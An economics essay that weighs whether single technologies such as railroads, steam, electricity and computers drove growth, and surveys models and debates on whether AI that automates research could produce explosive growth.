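*Railroad Redux* (2001), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a more specific complaint by two of the bank's economists, Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz. Fogel assumed that a country without railroads would have paid the water rates of 1890, but by then boats had been competing with trains for decades. Before that, groups that controlled the points where cargo changed vessels could charge almost what they liked, and dock workers there earned two to three times as much as other freight handlers. Holmes and Schmitz think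 the true figure is much larger than 5% but did not calculate one. Fogel had argued in his *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) that a monopolist's extra charges are mainly a transfer of income. That is a fair point, but it does not cover the slow working methods that dock unions defended. Some union dock workers in New Orleans worked 20% faster once railroads threatened their trade.

Paul David pointed out in 1969 that the method excludes some gains by design. If cheap transport lets a factory grow and larger factories have lower costs, the gain appears in the price of the factory's goods, which Fogel did not examine. David thought such effects might multiply the social saving by ten. He offered no examples, but Leunig suggests Sears, whose mail-order business had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could not have worked by canal. Social saving also excludes the productivity firms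 gain by moving closer together, the shift of workers from farms to industry, and anything people later invent because of the railroad.

Donaldson and Hornbeck's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2013) uses the spread of railroads across counties to estimate that removing them would have cut the value of farmland by 64%, and that more canals would have made up only 13% of the loss. The published version of the study puts the annual loss at 3.2% of GNP, because the yearly income from farmland was a small part of the economy. This is much closer to Fogel's figure than the 64% suggests.

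*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) examines the railroads' effect on manufacturing. Factories spent on average only about 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for each dollar of sales. Scarce credit and monopoly pricing kept them too small, so one more worker or load of timber would have added more value than it cost. The railroads removed neither obstacle, but they gave factories a reason to expand, and the extra output was worth more than it cost to produce.

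| Estimate for the United States in 1890 | Loss without railroads |
|---|---|
| Fogel, all freight | At most 4.7% of GNP |
| Fishlow, same method | About 10% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 5.5% of productivity, plus about 2.7% in freight costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population free to fall | 26.7% of productivity |

The last figure assumes that the population would have been two-thirds smaller because fewer people would have come. The row above it seems a better guide to human progress, since most of those people would have lived and worked somewhere else, though less productively. Even 26.7% equals only about 12 years of productivity growth at the rate of the time.

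Railroads mattered more where other transport was worse. Leunig reports social savings of around 20% to 40% of national income for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. In Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013), the economist who taught Fogel's paper with him sums up the lesson with the question "What is it substituting for?"

### General-purpose technologies

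The best case for decisive technologies starts from their effect on later invention, which Fogel left out. In a 1995 paper subtitled "Engines of Growth?", the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that is used in much of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Better chips, for example, make it worth designing new phones and engine controls, whose makers then want better chips.

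This loop runs between firms, and each firm ignores the benefits it brings to the others. A chip maker earns little of what phone makers gain from a better chip, so it invests too little, and phone makers do the same. American railroads are an extreme case, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg's larger estimate is that the companies kept only 7% of the value they created. The theory therefore predicts that gains will be large but slow to arrive.

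Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, measured the gains by growth accounting, which splits the growth in output per hour among its sources. The table gives his estimates for steam and electricity. The estimates for computers and communications equipment come from a 2013 study by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The methods differ somewhat, so only large differences between technologies are meaningful.

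| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.40 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

James Watt's improved steam engine had its largest effect about a hundred years after he patented it in 1769. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) attributes the delay to the machine itself, which reached its potential only when engineers adopted high-pressure steam after 1850. By the social-saving method, all the steam engines in Britain in 1800 were worth about 0.2% of national income. Better toll roads were worth about eight times as much in 1815.

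Electricity took about forty years to produce large productivity gains in factories, and Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains why. The first public power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-driven factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to every machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new factories, and few owners would tear down a sound old one. David credits electrification with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

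Computers made the largest contribution of the three. Between 1995 and 2004, more than four decades after the first commercial machines, they accounted for about half of all growth in American output per hour. This lasted less than ten years, but it is probably the closest any measured technology has come to driving a whole economy.

### Two per cent a year

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2.0% a year since the late 19th century, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Growth did not speed up, as it should have if each of these technologies had added its gains on top of the others'. At 2.0% a year, income doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150.

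Jones, whose equation for the growth of ideas underlies most models of an intelligence explosion, suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. The table above fits this, since each technology's contribution rises for some decades and then falls as another takes over. If so, electricity was vital to the 1920s even though it did not change the trend. But we would also expect steady 2% growth if no single invention mattered much. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to work out what Americans would have used instead of electricity, as Fogel did for railroads.

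The 2% growth figure also counts only what people buy and sell, so it misses much of the value of something like antibiotics. It describes a rich country after industrialisation. For most of earlier history, average income barely grew, so something did once raise the growth rate, and by more than any later invention has.

### Two other accounts of progress

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes that change to culture and institutions. He distinguishes knowing that a technique works from knowing why. Earlier societies, including medieval China, invented a great deal, but each invention tended to lead no further because nobody understood why it worked, and so nobody knew how to extend it or what else to try. In 17th- and 18th-century Europe, scholars shared their findings openly and came to think that knowledge of nature should be useful. If one ruler persecuted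 them, they could move to another country. Britain also had the craftsmen to build what they proposed. Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which used the weight of the atmosphere to push a piston down, came after experimenters had shown in the 1640s that the atmosphere has weight.

In this account, the steam engine is more a result of progress than a cause of it. But culture is hard to measure, and the economic historian Robert Allen has a simpler explanation of why industry began in Britain. Wages there were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there and hardly anywhere else. In his explanation, too, no single machine was decisive, because profit depended on local prices.

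The economist Robin Hanson, who described past growth as a series of steps, attributes progress to a very large number of small improvements, most of which people make while using a technology. Henry Ford, for example, cut the price of a Model T from $960 to $360 between 1909 and 1916 by rearranging known tools and tasks into a production line. Leunig estimates the social saving from this one product at about 1% of American national income in 1916. That is an upper limit, because few of the 577,000 people who bought the car that year would have paid the old price, but it is still striking beside the 4.7% for all the country's freight railroads combined.

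### Could one project outrun the world?

In late 2008 Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They agreed that machines would one day surpass people and that growth could then become extremely fast. But Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its AI so quickly that it overtook everyone else combined, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many firms selling one another tools and parts.

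Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to make better tools, which is recursive self-improvement carried out by people. His ideas changed computing everywhere, but his group did not pull ahead of the rest of the world, because others copied what was useful and built on it. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools saved people time but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the process that produces its ideas. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that modest change gave our species control of the planet.

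Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement rested on different views of what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly a few deep insights about design, which one team could find first, while Hanson thought it was mostly a great store of detailed knowledge, which no team could collect alone. Later AI systems partly support both views. One general design handles language, programming and mathematics, much as Yudkowsky would have expected, but it needed a vast amount of human writing and tens of billions of dollars, and several companies built it at about the same time.

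How far a leader gets depends on how fast it grows relative to everyone else. A project with a thousandth of the world's output has to double its relative size about ten times to match the rest of the world. If its relative size grows 50% a year, that takes 17 years, which is enough time for rivals to copy its methods, hire its staff or buy its products. If it doubles every three months, it takes two and a half years. Britain, the first industrial country, never grew nearly that fast relative to others, and its neighbours were industrialising within decades. Britain could not keep its methods secret for long, but an AI company can use a model for months before anyone outside sees it.

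### A machine that invents

The strongest reply to this evidence is that earlier technologies are the wrong comparison for a machine that does research. Such a machine could contribute to every technology at once, including its own, whereas a steam engine does not design better looms. IMF (2025) describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, makes the same connection, arguing that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new way of inventing, which raised the pace of technological progress in the long run but brought no rapid growth in productivity at the time.

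There have been other methods of invention. The economist Zvi Griliches applied the phrase to hybrid corn in 1957, because breeders had found a procedure for producing a superior variety for each district. Farmers in Iowa moved almost entirely to hybrids within a few years, but farmers in the South had to wait for varieties suited to their soil and climate. The method was powerful but worked only on corn. The microscope and the industrial research laboratory were useful in more fields. Mokyr gives scientific instruments a large part in sustaining progress, since each generation of them showed scientists things they could not have worked out by reasoning.

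Computers are the nearest precedent, because scientists and engineers in nearly every field have used them for half a century. Over that time, income per person kept growing at 2%. So a technology can be used throughout research without changing the growth trend, at least while people still do the parts that the machine can't. This is good evidence about AI that assists researchers, but weak evidence about AI that needs no human researchers.

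Garfinkel (2023) suggests in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that if AI replaces human labour in most fields, the closest parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Growth sped up greatly after both, but neither was a single technology. People domesticated different plants and animals in several parts of the world over thousands of years, and British industry drew on textiles, iron, coal and canals long before steam power became important. Two cases are also a weak basis for predicting a third.

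Fogel's method also fails for machine researchers. The alternative to a machine researcher is a human one, so at first the social saving is the salaries that a laboratory no longer pays. Once the machine makes discoveries that no affordable number of people could have made, the formula gives an absurdly large answer, as it would have if Fogel had counted the cost of hauling wheat by wagon even when that was several times the price of the wheat. The machine is then worth whatever its discoveries are worth, which nobody can calculate in advance.

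History is some guide to what happens after a discovery. The delays with steam and electricity came mostly from the time people took to improve the machines, rebuild factories and reorganise work. Inventions made by a machine would have to go through the same stages, though the machine might help shorten them. We can learn very little from history about the rate of discovery itself, because every past inventor was human and the number of inventors always took years to double.

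## How much would such a machine speed up the economy and science?

The machine would speed up the economy enormously only if it could do nearly all the work, because the tasks left to people would hold back the rest. Most economists who model AI accept this reasoning, but their results range from growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 to a mathematical singularity within six years. These economists disagree mainly about which tasks people will still do, and for how long. Science would also be limited by experiments, many of which take months or years however fast the machine is.

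### Weak links

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had become brittle in the cold. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident partly inspired a 1993 theory of production by Michael Kremer, the economist who also linked population to technology. Many products fail if any one part fails, however good the others are. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link.

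How much a weak link matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution that Whitfill and Wu estimated for researchers and computers, applied here to tasks. In the standard equation, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i* and *a*ᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If σ is close to 0, the scarcest task sets total output. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output in a single task makes the total unlimited. Anywhere in between, every task is essential.

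Suppose production takes ten equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. The equation then becomes

*Y* = 10 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀)

If each of the ten tasks produces 1, the total is 1. A task with unlimited output adds nothing to the sum in the bracket, so unlimited output in one task raises the total by only 11%. Unlimited output in five tasks doubles the total, and unlimited output in nine multiplies it by ten. The total becomes unlimited only when all ten tasks have unlimited output.

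These figures assume that workers stay idle once their tasks are automated. Suppose instead that ten workers do one task each, and that those whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones. With five tasks automated, each remaining task gets two workers, and total output quadruples. With nine automated, all ten workers do the last task, and output rises a hundredfold. Weak links are much less of an obstacle if displaced workers can easily move to work that machines can't do.

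Real tasks differ in size. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if tasks accounting for a share *s* of national income had unlimited output, and nothing else changed, total output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
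| One third | 1.11 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Free and unlimited software would make the United States about 2% richer at most, unless tasks can replace each other much more easily than economists think. The 19% in the third row comes from Jones's summer 2026 journal article and is for an AI that takes over all cognitive work.

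The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. A survey of many studies put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.3 on average, and later estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these figures, because some of the measured substitution comes from automating new tasks, which σ excludes. They also note that a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. But people operate these computers, so they are much weaker evidence about a machine that could also do the operators' work.

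### What past automation did for growth

To find out how much automation has mattered, Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a long list of tasks. Either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. A task passes to machines when they cost the same as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task while people hardly do.

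To estimate how many tasks had switched from people to machines, the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more tasks that each industry needed both in 1950 and now, and to judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, the automated share in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining this with official figures for output, wages and profits, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

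They then recalculated history as if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines still improve as fast as they really did, but they do only the one third of tasks that were already automated. In this version, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, disappears. The machines keep getting better at tasks that matter less and less, and by 2023 their owners' share of income is almost zero instead of 42%.

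The 87% covers every technology that automated new tasks after 1950, from payroll software to welding robots, so it can't be credited to any single one. But to have a comparable effect, a singularity-scale machine would have to keep automating tasks that people do now, because doing the tasks computers already handle ever faster would add little.

The size of the figure is much less certain than the logic. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation removes 57% of the growth. With σ at 0.5, it removes 134%, which would mean that everything else combined lowered productivity. If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the effect nearly vanishes. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in the results.

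### Two simulations of the future

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. Research has its own weak links, so machines have to take over research tasks as well.

In the first simulation, the pattern since 1950 continues. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

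That explosion happens only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth rises for decades and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so people could not tell from growth figures during that time which path they were on.

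The two simulations differ in how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of those tasks a year. They put the past rate at 1.7% for private business and about 4% for the computer industry. The slower simulation, which uses the private business rate, is therefore just below the threshold. Its growth builds up very gradually but would eventually approach 19% a year. A modest error in the measured rate would put private business above the threshold.

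The numbers have also changed between versions. In the January 2026 version, freezing automation removed "essentially all" of the growth, and incomes in 2060 were 19% above trend. In the March version, which the figures above come from, freezing automation removed 87% of the growth, and incomes in 2060 were 13% above trend. By May, the slides for a talk by Jones showed incomes 15% above trend in 2060, and growth of 13% in 2040 in the fast simulation. The conclusion that growth speeds up slowly if past patterns continue has held in every version, but the fast simulation has become considerably faster.

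### Two routes to explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every machine at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead divides research into sectors that help one another. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback between research sectors and the feedback through the economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

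Improvements in software, chips and funding can together make the growth of AI labour accelerate, even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of AI labour yields 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.3 of a doubling in computing power. AI labour is the product of the two, so it rises by 0.9 of a doubling, then 0.81, and growth gradually dies out. If higher output also pays for enough extra chips to add another 0.2, each round of growth is 1.1 times as large as the last.

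In their simulation, based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough. This is close to the result of Jones and Tonetti, whose model also produces explosive growth when automation is fast. The six years begin only when AI does all software research, which it did not yet do in December 2026.

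Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a broader case for explosive growth in September 2023. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, sets out their reasoning. They define explosive growth as the world economy growing 30% a year, about ten times the historical rate, which would double output every two to three years. Growth normally can't build on itself that strongly because money can buy more machines but not more people. If AI can do everything that workers do, money can buy more labour too.

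Suppose that doubling all machines, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^0.68, or about 1.6, because land and other fixed resources cause diminishing returns. Doubling research as well multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25, a figure that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues' work on the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Together, these two effects exactly double output. If doubling the inputs more than doubles output, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, which is hyperbolic growth.

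In a review of research on AI and economic growth, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough on its own. On this view, a brilliant computer without robots would be less likely to transform the economy than robots that can build and run factories.

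An economy run entirely by machines would grow quickly only if people invested far more of its output or machines became much cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the economy uses $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, loses 5% of that capital to wear each year and invests 20% of its output. If machines did all the work and nothing else changed, output would grow by only 3% a year. At present machine prices, growth of 30% would require investing seven-eighths of output. If machines cost a fifth as much, investing 20% would give growth of 35%. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far and how fast machines get cheaper once they can do everything.

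The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, doubts that the return on research would stay at 0.32 with millions of AI researchers, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. It also argues that large gains in one industry needn't add up to large gains overall. A pizzeria that got better the more it sold would eventually run out of customers, and better pizza ovens wouldn't help a hamburger restaurant. The point about returns is strong, because nobody has data on research near that scale. The pizza argument is weaker against machines that can do any job, because they could move to other industries.

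The think tank's further objection, that production would outrun what people want to consume, is also weaker than it looks, because GDP counts investment as well as consumption. Building factories, power stations and spacecraft would all add to growth.

### The assumptions that separate the forecasts

| Model | Work that machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | About 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
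| Jones and Tonetti, every industry like computers | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% in other sectors | Singularity within six years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | All human work | Growth of 30% a year or more |

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will improve. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

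Jones and Tonetti think people will do some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. A blogger at Bayesian Investor predicts in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that AI will outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The weak links that remain after 2030 would mostly be things like energy supply.

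Only some of these examples hold back production. Nobody can finish a data centre without electricians, but professional sport stays human because spectators want to watch humans, which doesn't limit the production of steel or chips. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly observes that baristas still have jobs although machines can pour coffee perfectly well. As goods get cheaper, people may spend a growing share of their income on such services, and measured growth would then slow down even if material goods were extraordinarily plentiful. How much that should count against the singularity argument depends on whether one cares about GDP or about what people can make.

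Predictions about the speed of automation rest on different evidence. Jones and Tonetti rely on a century of slow change, and Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 desert race showed they could work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. The Bayesian Investor blogger replies that AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what they learned on one task began to help with others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect.

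Neither recent AI progress nor the history of past machines settles how much such a machine would speed up the economy and science. The length of computer tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, but nobody has shown a similar trend for plumbing or nursing. Engineers had to design past machines afresh for each task. A machine that could learn a new job from instructions would avoid much of the delay this caused, though owners would still have to buy it, and customers and regulators would have to accept it.

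Firms can also reorganise work to get round a weak link. Dockers once carried sacks and barrels by hand. Shipping companies began packing goods in steel containers that a crane could lift, instead of building a machine to carry sacks and barrels. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this for AI by treating production as a series of steps and letting firms combine neighbouring steps into chains that AI carries out without a break. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because passing the work back and forth costs more than the loss in quality. Gains are uneven because a slightly better AI can make a much longer chain possible.

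Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks can't change in this way. They allow new methods of doing a task, such as a tractor in place of an ox, but every task on the list has to exist both in 1950 and now. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most, while the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks. The model also has no separate category for ideas that improve AI, so it can't represent AI improving itself. These complaints are reasonable and all point towards faster growth. But Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them, and nobody knows how much difference they would make.

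In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) identifies an equally important gap in the explosive models, which let research go arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. In his example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several successive rounds. Tools and methods limit how much research can be done in parallel, and improving them also takes research.

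If this ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the models that predict explosive growth are unaffected. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, growth speeds up but never explodes. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely. He says hardly anyone has measured the ceiling, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

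### Experiments, trials and construction

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. So the same machine could transform software design but have far less effect on cancer treatment.

Pure mathematics has almost no bottleneck of this kind, which is why AI agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem within days. Developing a vaccine is very different. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Nearly all of the eleven months in between went on manufacturing and testing, so a machine that did the design in a second would have brought the vaccine forward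 by two days.

More money can shorten only some of that time. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. With 60,000 volunteers they would have waited roughly half as long. But more volunteers could not have shortened the four weeks between the two doses, or the roughly two months of safety monitoring that regulators wanted after the second.

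A smarter machine could still help medicine a great deal by picking better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six. If better choices also raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. The gain from better choices would be larger, but it is harder to forecast because nobody knows how much of the failure rate comes from poor reasoning and how much from missing knowledge that only trials can supply.

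Researchers can sometimes replace a slow measurement with a quick one. In the 1990s regulators began approving HIV drugs that reduced the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to count deaths. They could do this because long studies had shown that the amount of virus predicted who would fall ill. Ageing has no equally trusted measure, so finding out whether a drug lengthens healthy human life could take decades. A machine might find such a measure, but researchers would have to check it against people who had grown old.

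Some fields also need large equipment that takes years to build. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. Robots could build a collider faster, and a better theory might make a smaller one sufficient. AI research is also slowed by training runs, because parts of a run can't start until earlier parts finish. Trammell notes that extra chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run.

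Conversable Economist suggests that if AI research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, this could matter more than its effect on economic growth. Growth figures would barely reflect such a gain, just as they left out much of the value of antibiotics.

### What AI had done to the economy by late 2026

Measurements so far give only weak signals. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, even the firmest findings about AI and jobs deserve scepticism because companies began using the current language models so recently. Any lasting effect would probably take years to show up in employment, output or productivity figures.

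Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it, so extra output from construction is not evidence of higher productivity.

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity even over the next decade. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. After ten years, output would be less than 1% higher under the first estimate and about 7% higher under the second. Productivity growth often changes by more than 0.7 points from one year to the next, so two or three years of data aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

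These weak signals roughly match what Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies for these years. They count against the fast simulation, at least on its original schedule, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year and the American economy has stayed well below that path. The signals don't test the six-year period that Davidson and colleagues describe, because it has not begun.

Another figure to watch is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this share climbs towards 100% if machines are on their way to taking over every task, and eventually falls towards zero if some essential tasks stay human for good. In American private business it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, before the present generation of AI could have had much effect.
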